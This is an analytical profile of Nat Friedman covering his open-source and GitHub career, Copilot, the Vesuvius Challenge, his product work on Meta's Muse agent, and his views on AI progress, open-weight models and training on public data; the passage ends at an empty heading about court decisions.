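# Nat Friedman on open-source AI, AI progress and Meta's superintelligence work

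## Friedman's career from open-source software to Meta

Nat Friedman (born 1977) is an American software entrepreneur, investor and executive. He co-founded two companies that built on open-source software, ran the code-hosting site GitHub from 2018 to 2021, and then invested in AI start-ups with Daniel Gross. In June 2025 he joined Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. As of late 2026 he is head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that contains Meta's AI research and products. His opinions on AI come mostly from things he has built, bought or tinkered with.

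Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share under its licence. People in AI often use the term more loosely. A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) set during training. If the developer lets anyone download and run that file, the model is open-weight, even if the training data and code are not public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's service.

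Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects people to be using it within a few years. Meta also uses the slogan "personal superintelligence" for something much more modest, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or devices) that books travel and sends email.

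Friedman met the programmer Miguel de Icaza online in 1996, as a first-year student at MIT. In 1999 they founded the company later known as Ximian to write applications for GNOME, a free desktop for the Linux operating system. Novell, an older and much larger software company, bought Ximian in 2003. Friedman stayed at Novell until January 2010, by which time he was in charge of its technology and strategy for open source. In 2011 he and de Icaza founded another company based on open-source software, Xamarin, which sold tools for writing phone apps. The tools were built on Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET. Microsoft bought Xamarin in 2016, and Friedman joined Microsoft.

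### Buying and running GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code, propose changes to one another's projects and track bugs. By the mid-2010s, much of the open-source world worked there. In March 2023, Friedman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how Microsoft came to buy GitHub. In Friedman's first week or so at Microsoft, in the spring of 2016, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked him what the company should do, and Friedman said it should buy GitHub. Nadella said Microsoft had thought about it but wasn't sure it could get away with it.

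Friedman came back later with a memo. Companies used to leave the choice of software to their IT departments, he argued, and Microsoft knew how to sell to IT departments. Now developers were leading those decisions. A whole generation of them had no attachment to Microsoft, and the largest collection of that generation was on GitHub. If Microsoft bought the site and did "a merely competent job of running it", those developers might start to consider its other products. (There was also some noise about Google being interested, which Friedman thought GitHub's own team may have manufactured.)

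Nadella replied within six or seven minutes. After Friedman spoke for about twenty minutes to a room of senior executives, Nadella decided to go ahead with the deal, run GitHub independently, as Microsoft ran LinkedIn, and make Friedman its chief executive. He wondered whether two billion dollars would be enough. Microsoft announced the deal in June 2018 at $7.5 billion. Friedman's dates are somewhat imprecise. He puts the memo about a year after that first conversation and the announcement three weeks after the meeting, but the announcement came more than two years after the first conversation. His argument treated the goodwill of open-source developers as an asset that a large company could buy but could easily destroy, and had little to do with openness as a principle.

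Many developers expected Microsoft to ruin GitHub. News of the acquisition leaked on a Friday, and all weekend people posted that everyone should evacuate GitHub as quickly as possible. On Monday, Microsoft said that GitHub would stay independent and that Friedman, who came from open source, would run it. He thinks this persuaded at least a few people to wait some months before leaving.

Antitrust reviews in the EU and Washington then kept him from getting involved in GitHub for a while, so he spent a couple of months talking to its users. He recalled this in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded at the payments company's conference in April 2026. The users wanted to do more of their work inside GitHub, including the automatic testing and release of code. He found that the staff had "stage fright" and hardly dared ship anything because the founders' product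 was so well loved.

Friedman took over GitHub in October 2018. At nine on his first morning, he showed the heads of engineering and product a public list of complaints, sorted by users' votes, and asked them to fix one by the end of the day, then one every day for the next 100 days. He wanted developers to see that GitHub's priorities had not changed, whereas adding Skype integration first would have suggested that they had. He also quickly learned from the exercise which teams were good and which parts of the code were in poor shape. Friedman admitted to Patel that nobody knows whether it made a big difference, though he thinks it earned some trust.

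GitHub later launched a mobile app, a way to pay open-source maintainers, a cloud workspace for coding, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It also made six acquisitions. When Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, praised the site's condition in those years, Friedman joked that he "apparently needed to work on the scalability some more".

### From investor to Meta executive

Friedman stepped down in November 2021 and went back to start-ups. He invested with Daniel Gross, who had founded a search start-up and then worked on AI at Apple. Their firm, NFDG, backed young AI companies. The pair also ran AI Grant, which gives founders money and cloud computing, and put up prize money for the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read carbonised Roman scrolls.

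Friedman began working with Meta as an unpaid adviser. In May 2024 the company set up a small group to advise it on technology and products, made up of Friedman, Collison, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify and the investor Charlie Songhurst. The group was separate from the board of directors. Collison joined the board in April 2025, a year before he interviewed Friedman about Meta.

Friedman went from advising Meta to working there after its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025. In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg called that the scariest moment, according to 龙's Chinese report *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He blamed how he had built the team. He had hundreds of people or more working in parallel, as he would for Instagram's recommendation system, but training a language model needed a small group working closely together.

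So Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI organization. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. In the same weeks, news outlets reported that Meta was negotiating to hire Friedman and Gross and to buy part of their fund. On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to staff. Wang would head it, and Friedman would lead it with him and be responsible for AI products and applied research.

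A reorganisation in August 2025 formalised that division of labour. It split MSL into four parts: a lab for the largest models under Wang, a long-term research group, an infrastructure group, and Products and Applied Research under Friedman. Friedman's work at Meta should therefore be judged by the products people use, since Wang's side is responsible for the models behind them.

### What his group has shipped

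In August 2025 Meta licensed image and video technology from Midjourney, a maker of image-generating AI. Wang announced the deal, and Friedman's past role as an adviser to Midjourney isn't enough to show that he made the introduction. In September Meta released Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app. Many of the first people to comment called it "AI slop", slang for mass-produced synthetic filler, and said that nobody had asked for it. Vibes was part of the product side that Friedman ran, so as a manager he is responsible for its reception, whoever designed it.

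Friedman's colleagues have described in some detail his part in Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. In January 2026 he began using OpenClaw, an open-source agent by Peter Steinberger that people run on their own computers. He connected it to the cameras in his house and gave it his blood tests. It concluded that he was dehydrated, and he told it to do whatever it took to make him drink. It later told him to go to the kitchen and drink a bottle of water while it watched, then sent him a picture of himself drinking, captioned "Good job". He told the Stripe audience that this happened on 29 January and convinced him that the agent was serious.

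In an October 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said he thought Friedman was the first person at MSL to use OpenClaw, and described his mood as somewhere between excitement and fear. Friedman had also written a prompt that made the agent question its user in several rounds of psychological analysis. Wang tried it with Friedman beside him, on an agent that could read Wang's email and many of his photos, and compared the result to three years of therapy in one conversation. For several weeks the two spent nearly all their free time talking to their agents.

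In February, Wang and Friedman both wrote to Meta's board. Wang argued that an agent of this kind was close to the final form of the consumer product. Friedman sent two memos, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must", and Wang says the memos' ideas became the core of what the team built. A prototype was ready in one or two weeks and already had the mascot and several other features of the finished product.

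It occasionally delighted people but usually failed. Fixing that took seven months and fewer than 200 people, including those who worked on the model. The team listed more than a hundred behaviours that a good personal agent needs, wrote a test for each, and set a minimum score for release. Many versions of the model passed about 80 of the tests and failed 20, so the team didn't release them. The first version to pass every test was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3, one of Meta's own models.

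At launch, adults in the United States could use Muse through its own app or WhatsApp. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, the Associated Press reporter Ortutay (2026) wrote that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and described how Meta walls off each user's data. Ortutay ended the story by asking whether people would use Muse. It had millions of users within two weeks, 龙 reported.

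In *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, 龙 reported Wang as saying that if one person's point of view runs through all of Muse, it is Friedman's. Wang was promoting the product, but he had every reason to keep the credit for himself, so his remark carries some weight. Zuckerberg spreads the credit more widely, saying that he, "Nat" and "Alex" pieced together an early agent at home from open-source tools, and then saw that billions of people would want one that did not require buying a Mac Mini and typing in a terminal. Zuckerberg was certainly an early user. He told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that he had OpenClaw coaching him in mixed martial arts before Muse worked.

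The accounts agree that Friedman was there at the start, and Wang's also credits him with the early conviction and the product's character. Credit for the product's reliability is harder to assign, because Wang describes that mostly as repeated work on the model, and his own researchers would have done a large share of it.

### A giant company again

In April 2026, Friedman described his work at Meta in terms of speed. He said that if he could measure only one thing in a product team, it would be how long the team takes to go from having an idea to shipping it, watching how people use it and having a better idea. For an early product, he said, this should ideally take a day. He said big companies can do this too, and that Meta was "definitely doing it right now", though it took a huge change of culture.

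Friedman's best example is a tool Meta used internally to collect labels, the human judgements that go into training data. It was cumbersome and needed many approvals, so starting a labelling task took a lot of effort. People sensibly bundled many questions into one task and ran tasks less often, so they learned less. If the tool is easy to use and needs no approvals, any engineer can start a task whenever a question comes up. Friedman said that changing tools was among the first things he and his colleagues did.

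This mechanism is believable, but he gave no figures for how much faster Meta now ships, and Muse was still more than four months from release. The products don't clearly support him either. Vibes came out within three months of his arrival, and many people mocked it. Muse had a prototype in two weeks but stayed inside the company for seven months, and Wang credits its success to that patience. Both accounts can be true, because the team was running Friedman's loop on test users all that time. The speed of learning was what mattered, and Meta held back the release until the list was green.

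One objection to Friedman's move to Meta is that he had explained his departure from GitHub, in 2023, by saying he no longer wanted to work in a giant company. Two years later he joined one with far more users than GitHub ever had. Other criticism was aimed at Meta and Zuckerberg, and scepticism about the company's AI effort was common at the time and lasted well into 2026. Wang recalls a prevailing story on Wall Street that Meta was burning money on AI with nothing to show for it, and Ortutay noted that critics derided Zuckerberg's August essay as fantastical.

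Explaining how he manages, Friedman told a Stripe audience that large organisations decay until they are arranged "at the atomic level to prevent progress". He said nobody is to blame, since each person is following local incentives. Coordination gets harder roughly with the square of the headcount (ten people make 45 possible pairs, 200 make 19,900), so managers divide the work into pieces. Then no engineer can make a change that affects more than one piece without ten meetings and ten documents. He called this an affront to people's dignity.

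His remedy, which has to come from the top, is to ignore the organisation chart, work directly with whoever is doing the work, and let strong engineers change whatever they need to. He admitted that his way of running teams is confusing and "probably toxic in some ways".

On this view, a giant company is tolerable if its leader protects a small company inside it. Nadella protected GitHub this way under Friedman, and Wang says the leadership did the same for Muse by keeping other departments from getting involved. But Friedman's group at Meta is less independent than GitHub, which already had its own staff, product and users when it joined Microsoft. His group depends on Meta for models, computing power and access to WhatsApp. Few start-ups with the same idea in February 2026 could have matched that access.

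## AI progress and the products still missing

Since 2022 Friedman has argued that AI models have a "capability overhang", meaning they can do much more than anyone has built with them. He thinks this gap exists because nobody, including the people who train a model, knows what it is good for until they have used it. A lab could therefore train a better model every year and leave most of each model's value unused, unless people outside the lab experimented with it.

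Friedman gave Patel some examples in March 2023. Nobody realised how good OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, was until OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and released it as ChatGPT. OpenAI apparently didn't know either. Patel recalled that its press officer had told him to expect only a minor announcement. Friedman had early access to GPT-4 and used it a lot, yet he learned from someone else that it was far better than GPT-3 at Korean and Japanese.

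Friedman said progress runs "from hardware to researchers to tinkerers to products", and he saw unused potential throughout. The biggest models were trained on perhaps 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) when the world had millions. Researchers had good techniques that nobody had yet combined, and many were available only inside the labs, so tinkerers couldn't use them.

ChatGPT is a weaker example than it seems, because OpenAI had changed the model as well as the packaging. Friedman compared an untuned model to crude oil that needs refining, but that refining is more training. A product may be missing because nobody has thought of it or because the model can't yet do the job.

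### Five months of Copilot prototypes

GitHub Copilot is Friedman's best evidence, and it shows both causes. When GPT-3 came out, he was running GitHub and knew only that he had to build something with it. His first idea was a chatbot that answered programming questions, even though autocompletion now seems the obvious use for a model that predicts text.

The demonstrations were very impressive, but in use about a quarter of the answers were excellent and the rest were useless or wrong. The team then tried having the model write whole functions. The programmer pressed a key, waited, and read several versions of the code. The team offered several partly because it hoped to learn from which one people picked. Reading three versions took more effort than reading one, and often none of them was any good. Completing a single line in the editor's usual drop-down menu worked better, but it meant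 giving up longer suggestions.

The version of Copilot that worked combined several fixes. An engineer, Alex Graveley, suggested that Copilot propose a whole block of code when the cursor was at the start of one, and otherwise just finish the line. The proposal appeared in grey text ahead of the cursor, as in Gmail, so the programmer didn't have to ask for it. The team also found a model small enough to respond quickly and large enough to be accurate.

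All this took four or five months. Of the GitHub engineers who installed the early version, more than 60% were still using it 30 days later. Friedman found that extraordinary for something that constantly puts text in front of people while they work. (He also said that "40 something percent" switched it off, so one of the figures is slightly off.) GitHub's own staff were a friendly audience, but Copilot did well outside the company too, despite a copyright dispute over the public code it was trained on. By March 2023, Friedman said, it was writing more than half of its users' code on average, up from a little over 20% at launch, and he saw no reason the share shouldn't reach 95%.

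By building both products, GitHub found that there was an overhang for autocompletion, which mostly needed a better interface. There was much less of one for the chatbot, which needed a more reliable model, and OpenAI made it a hit only two years later.

### A bot, a grant programme and 2,512 GPUs

In September 2022, after leaving GitHub, Friedman released natbot, a small program that let GPT-3 use a web browser. It reduced each page to a text list of links, buttons and fields, and GPT-3 replied with a command to click, type or scroll. His site nat.dev let people send the same prompt to several companies' models and compare the answers side by side.

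He also funded other people to build AI products. Patrick Collison told the Stripe audience that Friedman and Gross had noticed great breakthroughs in AI but hardly anyone working on products, and had put out a call for AI products in the summer of 2022. The call was for AI Grant, which offered each start-up a $250,000 investment. Early recipients included Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Cursor, a code editor.

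In 2023, when start-ups were struggling to rent AI chips, Friedman and Gross set up the Andromeda cluster. It opened with 2,512 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and start-ups could book short training runs without signing long contracts. Only companies the pair had invested in could count on access, though others could ask for it. Andromeda helped some builders, and it was also a good reason to accept the pair's investment. nat.dev was more useful to tinkerers without an investor.

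### Why the products were slow to come

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, began interviewing Friedman and Gross in October 2022 because all three thought too little was happening in AI. According to Stratechery's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, the first interview covered the making of Copilot and why software would become "truly deflationary". ChatGPT came out the next month. By December, Thompson was asking what would stay valuable once text was easy to produce. Friedman's answer, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Ben Thompson interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* (2022), was things people trust and "surprising ideas that are true". He added that society might be better off if people no longer believed a text just because it sounded authoritative.

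Friedman stated his thesis most fully in *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (Thompson, 2024). AI researchers were arguing over whether computing power, new algorithms or data limited progress. Friedman said that for progress people can feel, the limit was interfaces and products. He said there was still "a massive capability overhang" and that he was shocked by how little had happened. Gross said that if all AI research stopped that day, people could still make valuable products from existing models, and Friedman agreed completely.

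Friedman thought these products were missing partly because many of the first AI founders were researchers who wanted to keep doing research and copied OpenAI. He also thought that the best product people were busy with work that was already going well, and that some ideas just take a long time. For example, travellers carried their luggage through airports for years before someone put wheels on a suitcase.

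In the same interview, though, he described a problem that a clever interface could not have solved. When he got early access to GPT-4, he plugged it into natbot and expected a big improvement, but natbot got only slightly better. He concluded that the training data contained too few examples of browsing and taking actions on the web, and that a model needs many good examples of whatever you want it to do.

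By April 2026 this had become a large part of his view. Models "are what they eat", he told the Stripe audience, and he described a map still partly covered in fog where nobody had built good data sets. John Collison, Stripe's president, asked why models were so much worse at finance than at coding. Friedman replied that good practice tasks for finance could be made, but that it was hard and took good people. He had described a shortage of entrepreneurs in 2022, but the shortage he described in 2026 was largely of training data, which comes earlier in his chain. Muse fits the later account because it passed its release tests only with a specially trained model.

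Tinkering still produces useful results where the models are strong. Friedman bought a skin scanner on eBay for a few thousand dollars, but its software would not run because the seller had left out a security dongle. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked out how the device operated, drew on academic papers about skin imaging, and wrote new software for about $100, which Friedman thinks is better than the original.

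### Ceilings, floors and efficient markets

Friedman's belief that people leave obvious things undone extends beyond AI. On his home page, nat.org, he lists among his convictions that the efficient market hypothesis "is a lie" and at best "a very lossy heuristic". In finance, the hypothesis is that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably find bargains. Friedman uses the term more loosely, for the assumption that if an idea were good, someone would already be doing it.

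As evidence, he told Patel that he had asked traders at a very successful hedge fund what would happen if their best trader went online for ten minutes a month and explained strategies that were already 30 days old. They said the fund would lose about 80% of its profits, and that the strategies would have to be ten years old for the damage to be small.

Friedman takes this as strong evidence that the world is inefficient. It is evidence against the most extreme form of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which prices reflect even secret information. But it tends to support the more usual form, which covers only public information, because the profits disappear once everyone knows the trick. The story does show that others can miss a simple, valuable idea for years, which is enough to support his argument about products.

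Friedman also advises in the list that "you should probably work on raising the ceiling, not the floor". Raising the floor means bringing people up to a standard that others already enjoy, while raising the ceiling means extending what is possible at the top. His example is internet access in Africa. Technology companies and American universities tried satellites, balloons, drones and cheap laptops, mostly with disappointing results. Africa instead got the internet through the mobile phone, which began as a toy for rich people at around $10,000 and got cheaper. Friedman expects something similar in AI, and in 2024 he told Thompson that the price of using models would keep falling by 90% a year.

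He put "probably" in that sentence because he knows of exceptions. He cites the successful effort to ensure that nobody would die of smallpox again, and the campaign against guinea worm. These are bigger exceptions than he allows. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, so one success on that scale can outweigh many failed balloons. Guinea worm doesn't fit his rule because rich countries had none, so no one was going to develop an expensive cure for rich customers that later became cheap. His rule works best for things the rich also want to buy, which clearly include AI models.

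### The Vesuvius Challenge

Friedman tested his beliefs about neglected opportunities on a library that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. Excavators found it at Herculaneum in the eighteenth century, and hundreds of its papyrus scrolls survive as lumps of charcoal that crumble when opened. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, had already read a burnt scroll from En-Gedi, near the Dead Sea, by X-raying it and flattening the layers on a computer. The ink in that scroll showed up brightly, but Herculaneum ink absorbs X-rays about as much as the papyrus does, so a person looking at the scans sees no writing.

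Seales's lab trained a neural network to recognise the faint pattern that ink leaves in X-ray scans, using fragments that had broken off the scrolls. Infrared photographs show the letters on some of these fragments, so the lab could match a photograph to a scan of the same piece. Nobody knew whether this would work inside a rolled scroll, where the ink presses against the next layer instead of being exposed to air.

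In March 2023 Friedman, Gross and Seales opened the problem to everyone. Friedman believed Seales's group would solve it alone, but that it might take several years, and there were many possible methods to try. The Vesuvius Challenge's Grand Prize ($700k/$100k/$50k) required a team to read four passages of at least 140 characters each by December 31, with no more than 15% of the characters missing or illegible. Friedman put the chance of success in 2023 at about 50%. The Vesuvius Challenge (2024) later disclosed that most of the organisers had thought it was under 30%.

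They were too pessimistic. Casey Handmer, a contestant, noticed a crackled texture in the shape of letters on flattened scans. Luke Farritor, a student in Nebraska, trained a model on that texture and read the first word, "purple". Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, adapted models trained on the fragments so that they worked inside the scroll. Farritor and Nader joined Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zurich who had written software for tracing the papyrus, and the three won with 15 columns of an unknown text about pleasure, about 5% of the scroll.

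Friedman's list also includes the idea that it is often more accurate to model the world as 500 people than as 8 billion. Few people would have included these three among the 500.

A single large prize would have encouraged everyone to hoard their discoveries, so the contest's organisers gave out smaller prizes every couple of months and required winners to publish their work. They also hired people to trace the papyrus layers by hand, which was controversial at the time. Handmer found the crackle in the sheets those employees had flattened. The contest also built on Seales's two decades of groundwork, and its result supports combining open competition with forced sharing and paid labour.

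Progress then slowed. The organisers aimed to read 90% of four scrolls in 2024, but tracing cost more than $100 per square centimetre and they missed the goal. In June 2026, the Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) announced the first complete reading of a scroll. The reading covers all that survives of the roll, which is the lower part of some 22 columns, apparently from a Stoic work on ethics. Earlier attempts to open the roll had destroyed its outer layers. Most of the research team had started as contestants. A sharper scan of the 2023 scroll also made its ink directly visible, and the ink matched the prize-winning text.

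Friedman had hoped that reading one scroll would bring in a great deal of money for the rest. The number of scanned scrolls grew from two when he spoke to Patel to 45 by the time of Scientific American's *Ancient Roman scrolls destroyed by Mount Vesuvius digitally unrolled in full*. But he was still the main sponsor in 2026, when he put up another million dollars. The Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* offers the prize for fully unrolling another scroll with no more than eight hours of human input. The organisers now think the hard part is doing this automatically and reliably for every scroll (Vesuvius Challenge, *Open Problems*, 2026). That is still some way off. In November, after reviewing 25 submissions, Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) announced a $50,000 prize for the first readable text from one more scroll in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000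 years*.

### From diminishing returns to the singularity

Getting people out of the process is also what Friedman expects to speed up AI itself, though he used to stress a different limit. When Patel asked in 2023 where the optimists were wrong, Friedman answered that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. He guessed that GPT-4 had cost about a hundred times as much to train as GPT-3, and it clearly wasn't a hundred times as capable. He would have been surprised if it were worth a hundred times as much money, either. (He pointed out that Patel was making him argue against something he was very bullish about.)

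In 2024 he gave Thompson several reasons why AI progress might slow: extra data might stop making models smarter, fresh data might run out, or the two or three leading companies might each botch a training run. He was equally sure that AI was in a bubble and that it would be far better in five years, even if there were "a small winter" along the way.

At Stripe in April 2026 he said that this is "the slow part of the singularity", meaning the period in which AI begins to improve itself. Models still get better through the work of researchers, who hold meetings, make mistakes and have to sleep. Every lab's main project, he said, is to take those people out of the loop. Once AI systems do the research, they can work all night and in as many copies as a data centre will hold, and he expects progress to bend sharply upwards. He gave no date, but said that even the field's pessimists think in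 terms of 15 or 20 years. (He also advised the audience to buy next year's computer immediately, since he expected prices to rise. John Collison added that smartphone shipments were already falling because memory had become too expensive.)

The two views are compatible, because a hundredfold increase in spending can bring less than a hundredfold gain even as automated researchers find better uses for the money. But Friedman also told Thompson that researchers had far more ideas than computing power to test them, which is a harder problem for the 2026 forecast. If that is still true, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing power. They will also need training data, which Friedman says people still have to work hard to create.

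Friedman's own scroll project was at about this stage in June 2026. Seales told Scientific American that AI coding agents have sped up the team's experiments, because people no longer have to write every program by hand. But the organisers of the Vesuvius Challenge said their methods still needed human input, and the 2027 prize is meant to remove most of it. This fits Friedman's picture of a slow, partly automated period. For his forecast to come true, AI systems would also have to improve their own successors, and faster scroll reading isn't evidence that they can.

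## Open models, their spread and training on public data

In Friedman's view, AI progress depends on tinkerers having access to the models. He has argued that it is good for many people to have them, predicted that many people will have them anyway, and claimed that companies can legally train them on public data. These claims are separate, because a technology can spread and still do harm, and a company can train a model on public data without releasing it, as GitHub and OpenAI did with Copilot.

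### Llama on a laptop

In March 2023 Patel asked Friedman whether, after a life in open source, he was happy with how AI had turned out. Friedman said his opinion had been changing because he was increasingly worried about accidents and misuse. He still thought it was probably better for more people to "tinker with and use these models, at least in their current state".

Friedman gave the example of Georgi Gerganov, a programmer who had got Meta's language model Llama to run on an Apple laptop a few days earlier by storing each parameter in four bits. Such models normally use 16 bits, so this cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. Friedman installed it and thought it was almost as good as GPT-3, which people could use only through OpenAI's service. He said that having more access lets you try more things.

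Llama is an awkward example because Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies remained available.

The main objection to open-weight models is that a release cannot be undone, even if it was a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it has no such control over other people's copies, and anyone with the file can train away the model's refusals.

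Friedman's answer, which he gave as a qualification, is that the models of early 2023 were too weak for such a mistake to do much harm. That was reasonable for a model at the level of GPT-3. But he didn't say how to tell when it would stop being true, and models have improved enormously since.

Others defend openness without that limit. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a 2026 op-ed written with a co-author, Xu argues that open models are mostly safer because more engineers can correct unwanted behaviour and fix bugs in the software that runs them. This argument works better for software than for weights. Anyone can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, and a user who wants the unwanted behaviour won't install the correction. Xu has better arguments about privacy (a company can run an open model without sending its data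 anywhere) and competition with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are reasons to accept some risk. Xu also concedes that open models near the frontier need watching.

Another reply is that a company does little for safety by withholding a model if people can already download an equally good one. This is probably the best defence of most releases, but it can't justify releasing a model better than any already available.

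Friedman's case is practical throughout. Richard Stallman, who launched the free software movement in 1983, makes a moral one: users are entitled to inspect, change and share the programs they run, whether or not this produces better software. When Patel raised it, Friedman said that Stallman was prescribing an ideology instead of observing what people want, which is mostly freedom from having to configure their graphics card. (He allowed that there are places where freedom is really valuable.)

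Friedman is probably right about what people want, but Stallman's claim is about what they are owed, so their preferences can't refute it. The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions as AI gets stronger. A right to modify software still applies when the software is powerful, but openness may no longer be "probably better" once the likely harm exceeds the value of more tinkering.

Friedman told Patel that open source does well at infrastructure and self-contained components but worse at products that need one person's taste. Contributors who got the software for free feel entitled to push it in their own direction, he said, whereas a company can have a boss who decides. Dylan Field, the head of the design-software company Figma, had argued to him that open source has too few designers. Friedman thought governance and the difficulty of keeping up a close exchange with a set of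 users mattered more.

The history of Muse mostly supports him. The open-source OpenClaw came first, but making something similar for millions of people took a company with the authority to hold back a release.

### "The year of proliferation"

Proliferation here means the spread of the ability to train and run strong models. Friedman had seen one attempt at containment fail. When he was young, he thought Microsoft might use patents to stop open source, but when Microsoft bought GitHub, it pledged its whole patent portfolio to open source.

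Friedman gave Patel three reasons to expect AI models to spread. Models are "not that hard to train", and the best practices would fit on a couple of sheets of paper. The data is mostly public because it comes from the internet. The chips are mostly commodities, which exist because of video games and keep getting more efficient.

The labs' secrets can be worth a lot. Friedman reckoned that a technique that makes a $100 million training run 50% more efficient is worth $50 million. But the secrets are simple, and the people who know them lived in the same group houses in California, where employers can't enforce non-compete agreements. He joked that to keep secrets, the labs would have to get everybody their own house and move to Connecticut.

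The only counterargument Friedman saw was that if each generation of models costs far more to train than the last, only a few companies will be able to afford it. He wasn't confident that a trillion-dollar model would be much more valuable than a hundred-billion-dollar one, or that anyone would need to spend that much. A company prepared to spend a trillion dollars on training could offer researchers enormous bounties for cheaper methods, and some smart people would find them.

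Two of his three reasons soon looked weaker, partly because of his own experience. Within months of calling the hardware a commodity, he and Gross were building the Andromeda cluster because start-ups couldn't rent enough of it. He also told Patel that nobody in open source would be short of data for a long time, though he advised people to scrape good data before its owners blocked access. By 2026 he thought good training data was scarce, and he meant a kind that isn't readily available on the internet.

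The prediction itself has held up better. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones. American start-ups in coding and law use Chinese models every day, according to Xu. Running a strong model at home has also become easier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. An individual can own that hardware, though it has far more memory than a laptop.

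Far fewer people can train such a model. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. Very few organisations can risk that much. But the money pays for much more than one training run, including the data centres that will serve Meta's products, so it doesn't show that Friedman's trillion-dollar model is coming.

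A single training run can cost far less. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, both used 10^26 arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for special rules on the most powerful models.

Renting the chips for a run of that size would cost roughly $140 million at two dollars per chip-hour. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 of these operations a second and in practice might reach 40% of that, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. Andromeda's 2,512 chips would take a little over three years to do this. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and the experiments that come before the final run, which may well cost more than the run itself.

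That is far less than the trillion dollars Friedman doubted anyone would need to spend, though the largest runs may cost more. Even so, the ability to train models may not spread. Only the labs that find clever methods can use them until somebody leaks or rediscovers them, and a lab with more chips can test more ideas.

Another route, which Friedman didn't list, is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). If some of the models close behind the leaders depend on distillation, the gap could stay small even with few developers able to reach the frontier on their own.

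### Friedman's claim about fair use

GitHub announced Copilot on 29 June 2021. Programmers on the forum Hacker News asked what right GitHub had to train it on their code. Friedman, posting as natfriedman, answered that, in general, "training ML [machine learning] systems on public data is fair use" and "the output belongs to the operator, just like with a compiler". He linked to the position OpenAI had submitted to the US patent office and said GitHub was eager to take part in the coming policy discussion.

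Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people use some copyrighted work without permission. Courts decide case by case, based on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to qualify. GitHub was more careful than Friedman when it wrote on its product page that training on public data "is considered fair use across the machine learning community", which is a claim about what people who train models think.

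The replies on Hacker News were mostly hostile. Several people pointed out that public code comes with conditions, because most open-source licences require at least that copies carry the author's name. These include the MIT licence, which Friedman later told Patel might be underrated because it is so simple. Someone asked whether they could train a model on leaked Windows source code. Another reminded Friedman that nobody at Ximian had been allowed to look at Microsoft's .NET code because its licence was restrictive, even though the code was openly viewable.

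The compiler comparison was the weakest part. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and doing so doesn't change who owns the work. One person asked whether you could compile the Linux kernel and then ignore its licence because you had operated the compiler. GitHub itself had found that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions might contain verbatim snippets from the training data. Over millions of suggestions, that could mean thousands of copied snippets, and a programmer who received one couldn't tell whose code it was.

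GitHub Support told one developer that GitHub had used all public code on the site to train Copilot, regardless of licence, according to an email quoted in *GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, a collection of reactions from July 2021. Kühn (2022) says in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, privately asked Friedman and others at Microsoft and GitHub for legal references on the matter and received none. The charity also asked them why Microsoft hadn't trained Copilot on its own large private codebases, such as Office, if licences were no concern. They had no immediate answer.

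Kühn found only one major American case close to the question. An appeals court let Google copy whole books so that people could search them and see snippets. Helping people find a book is quite different from writing new ones. A comparable product for code would have pointed programmers to the original project, where they could follow its licence.

Friedman had some scholarly support. The law review article *Fair Learning* argues that AI systems should generally be free to train on copyrighted databases, because broad access makes them better, safer and fairer, and because training often uses the work for a new purpose. But it also warns that courts might see a giant company copying an entire database for profit as a free rider. Friedman's position was defensible in 2021, but he presented it as settled law.

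### What the courts have decided

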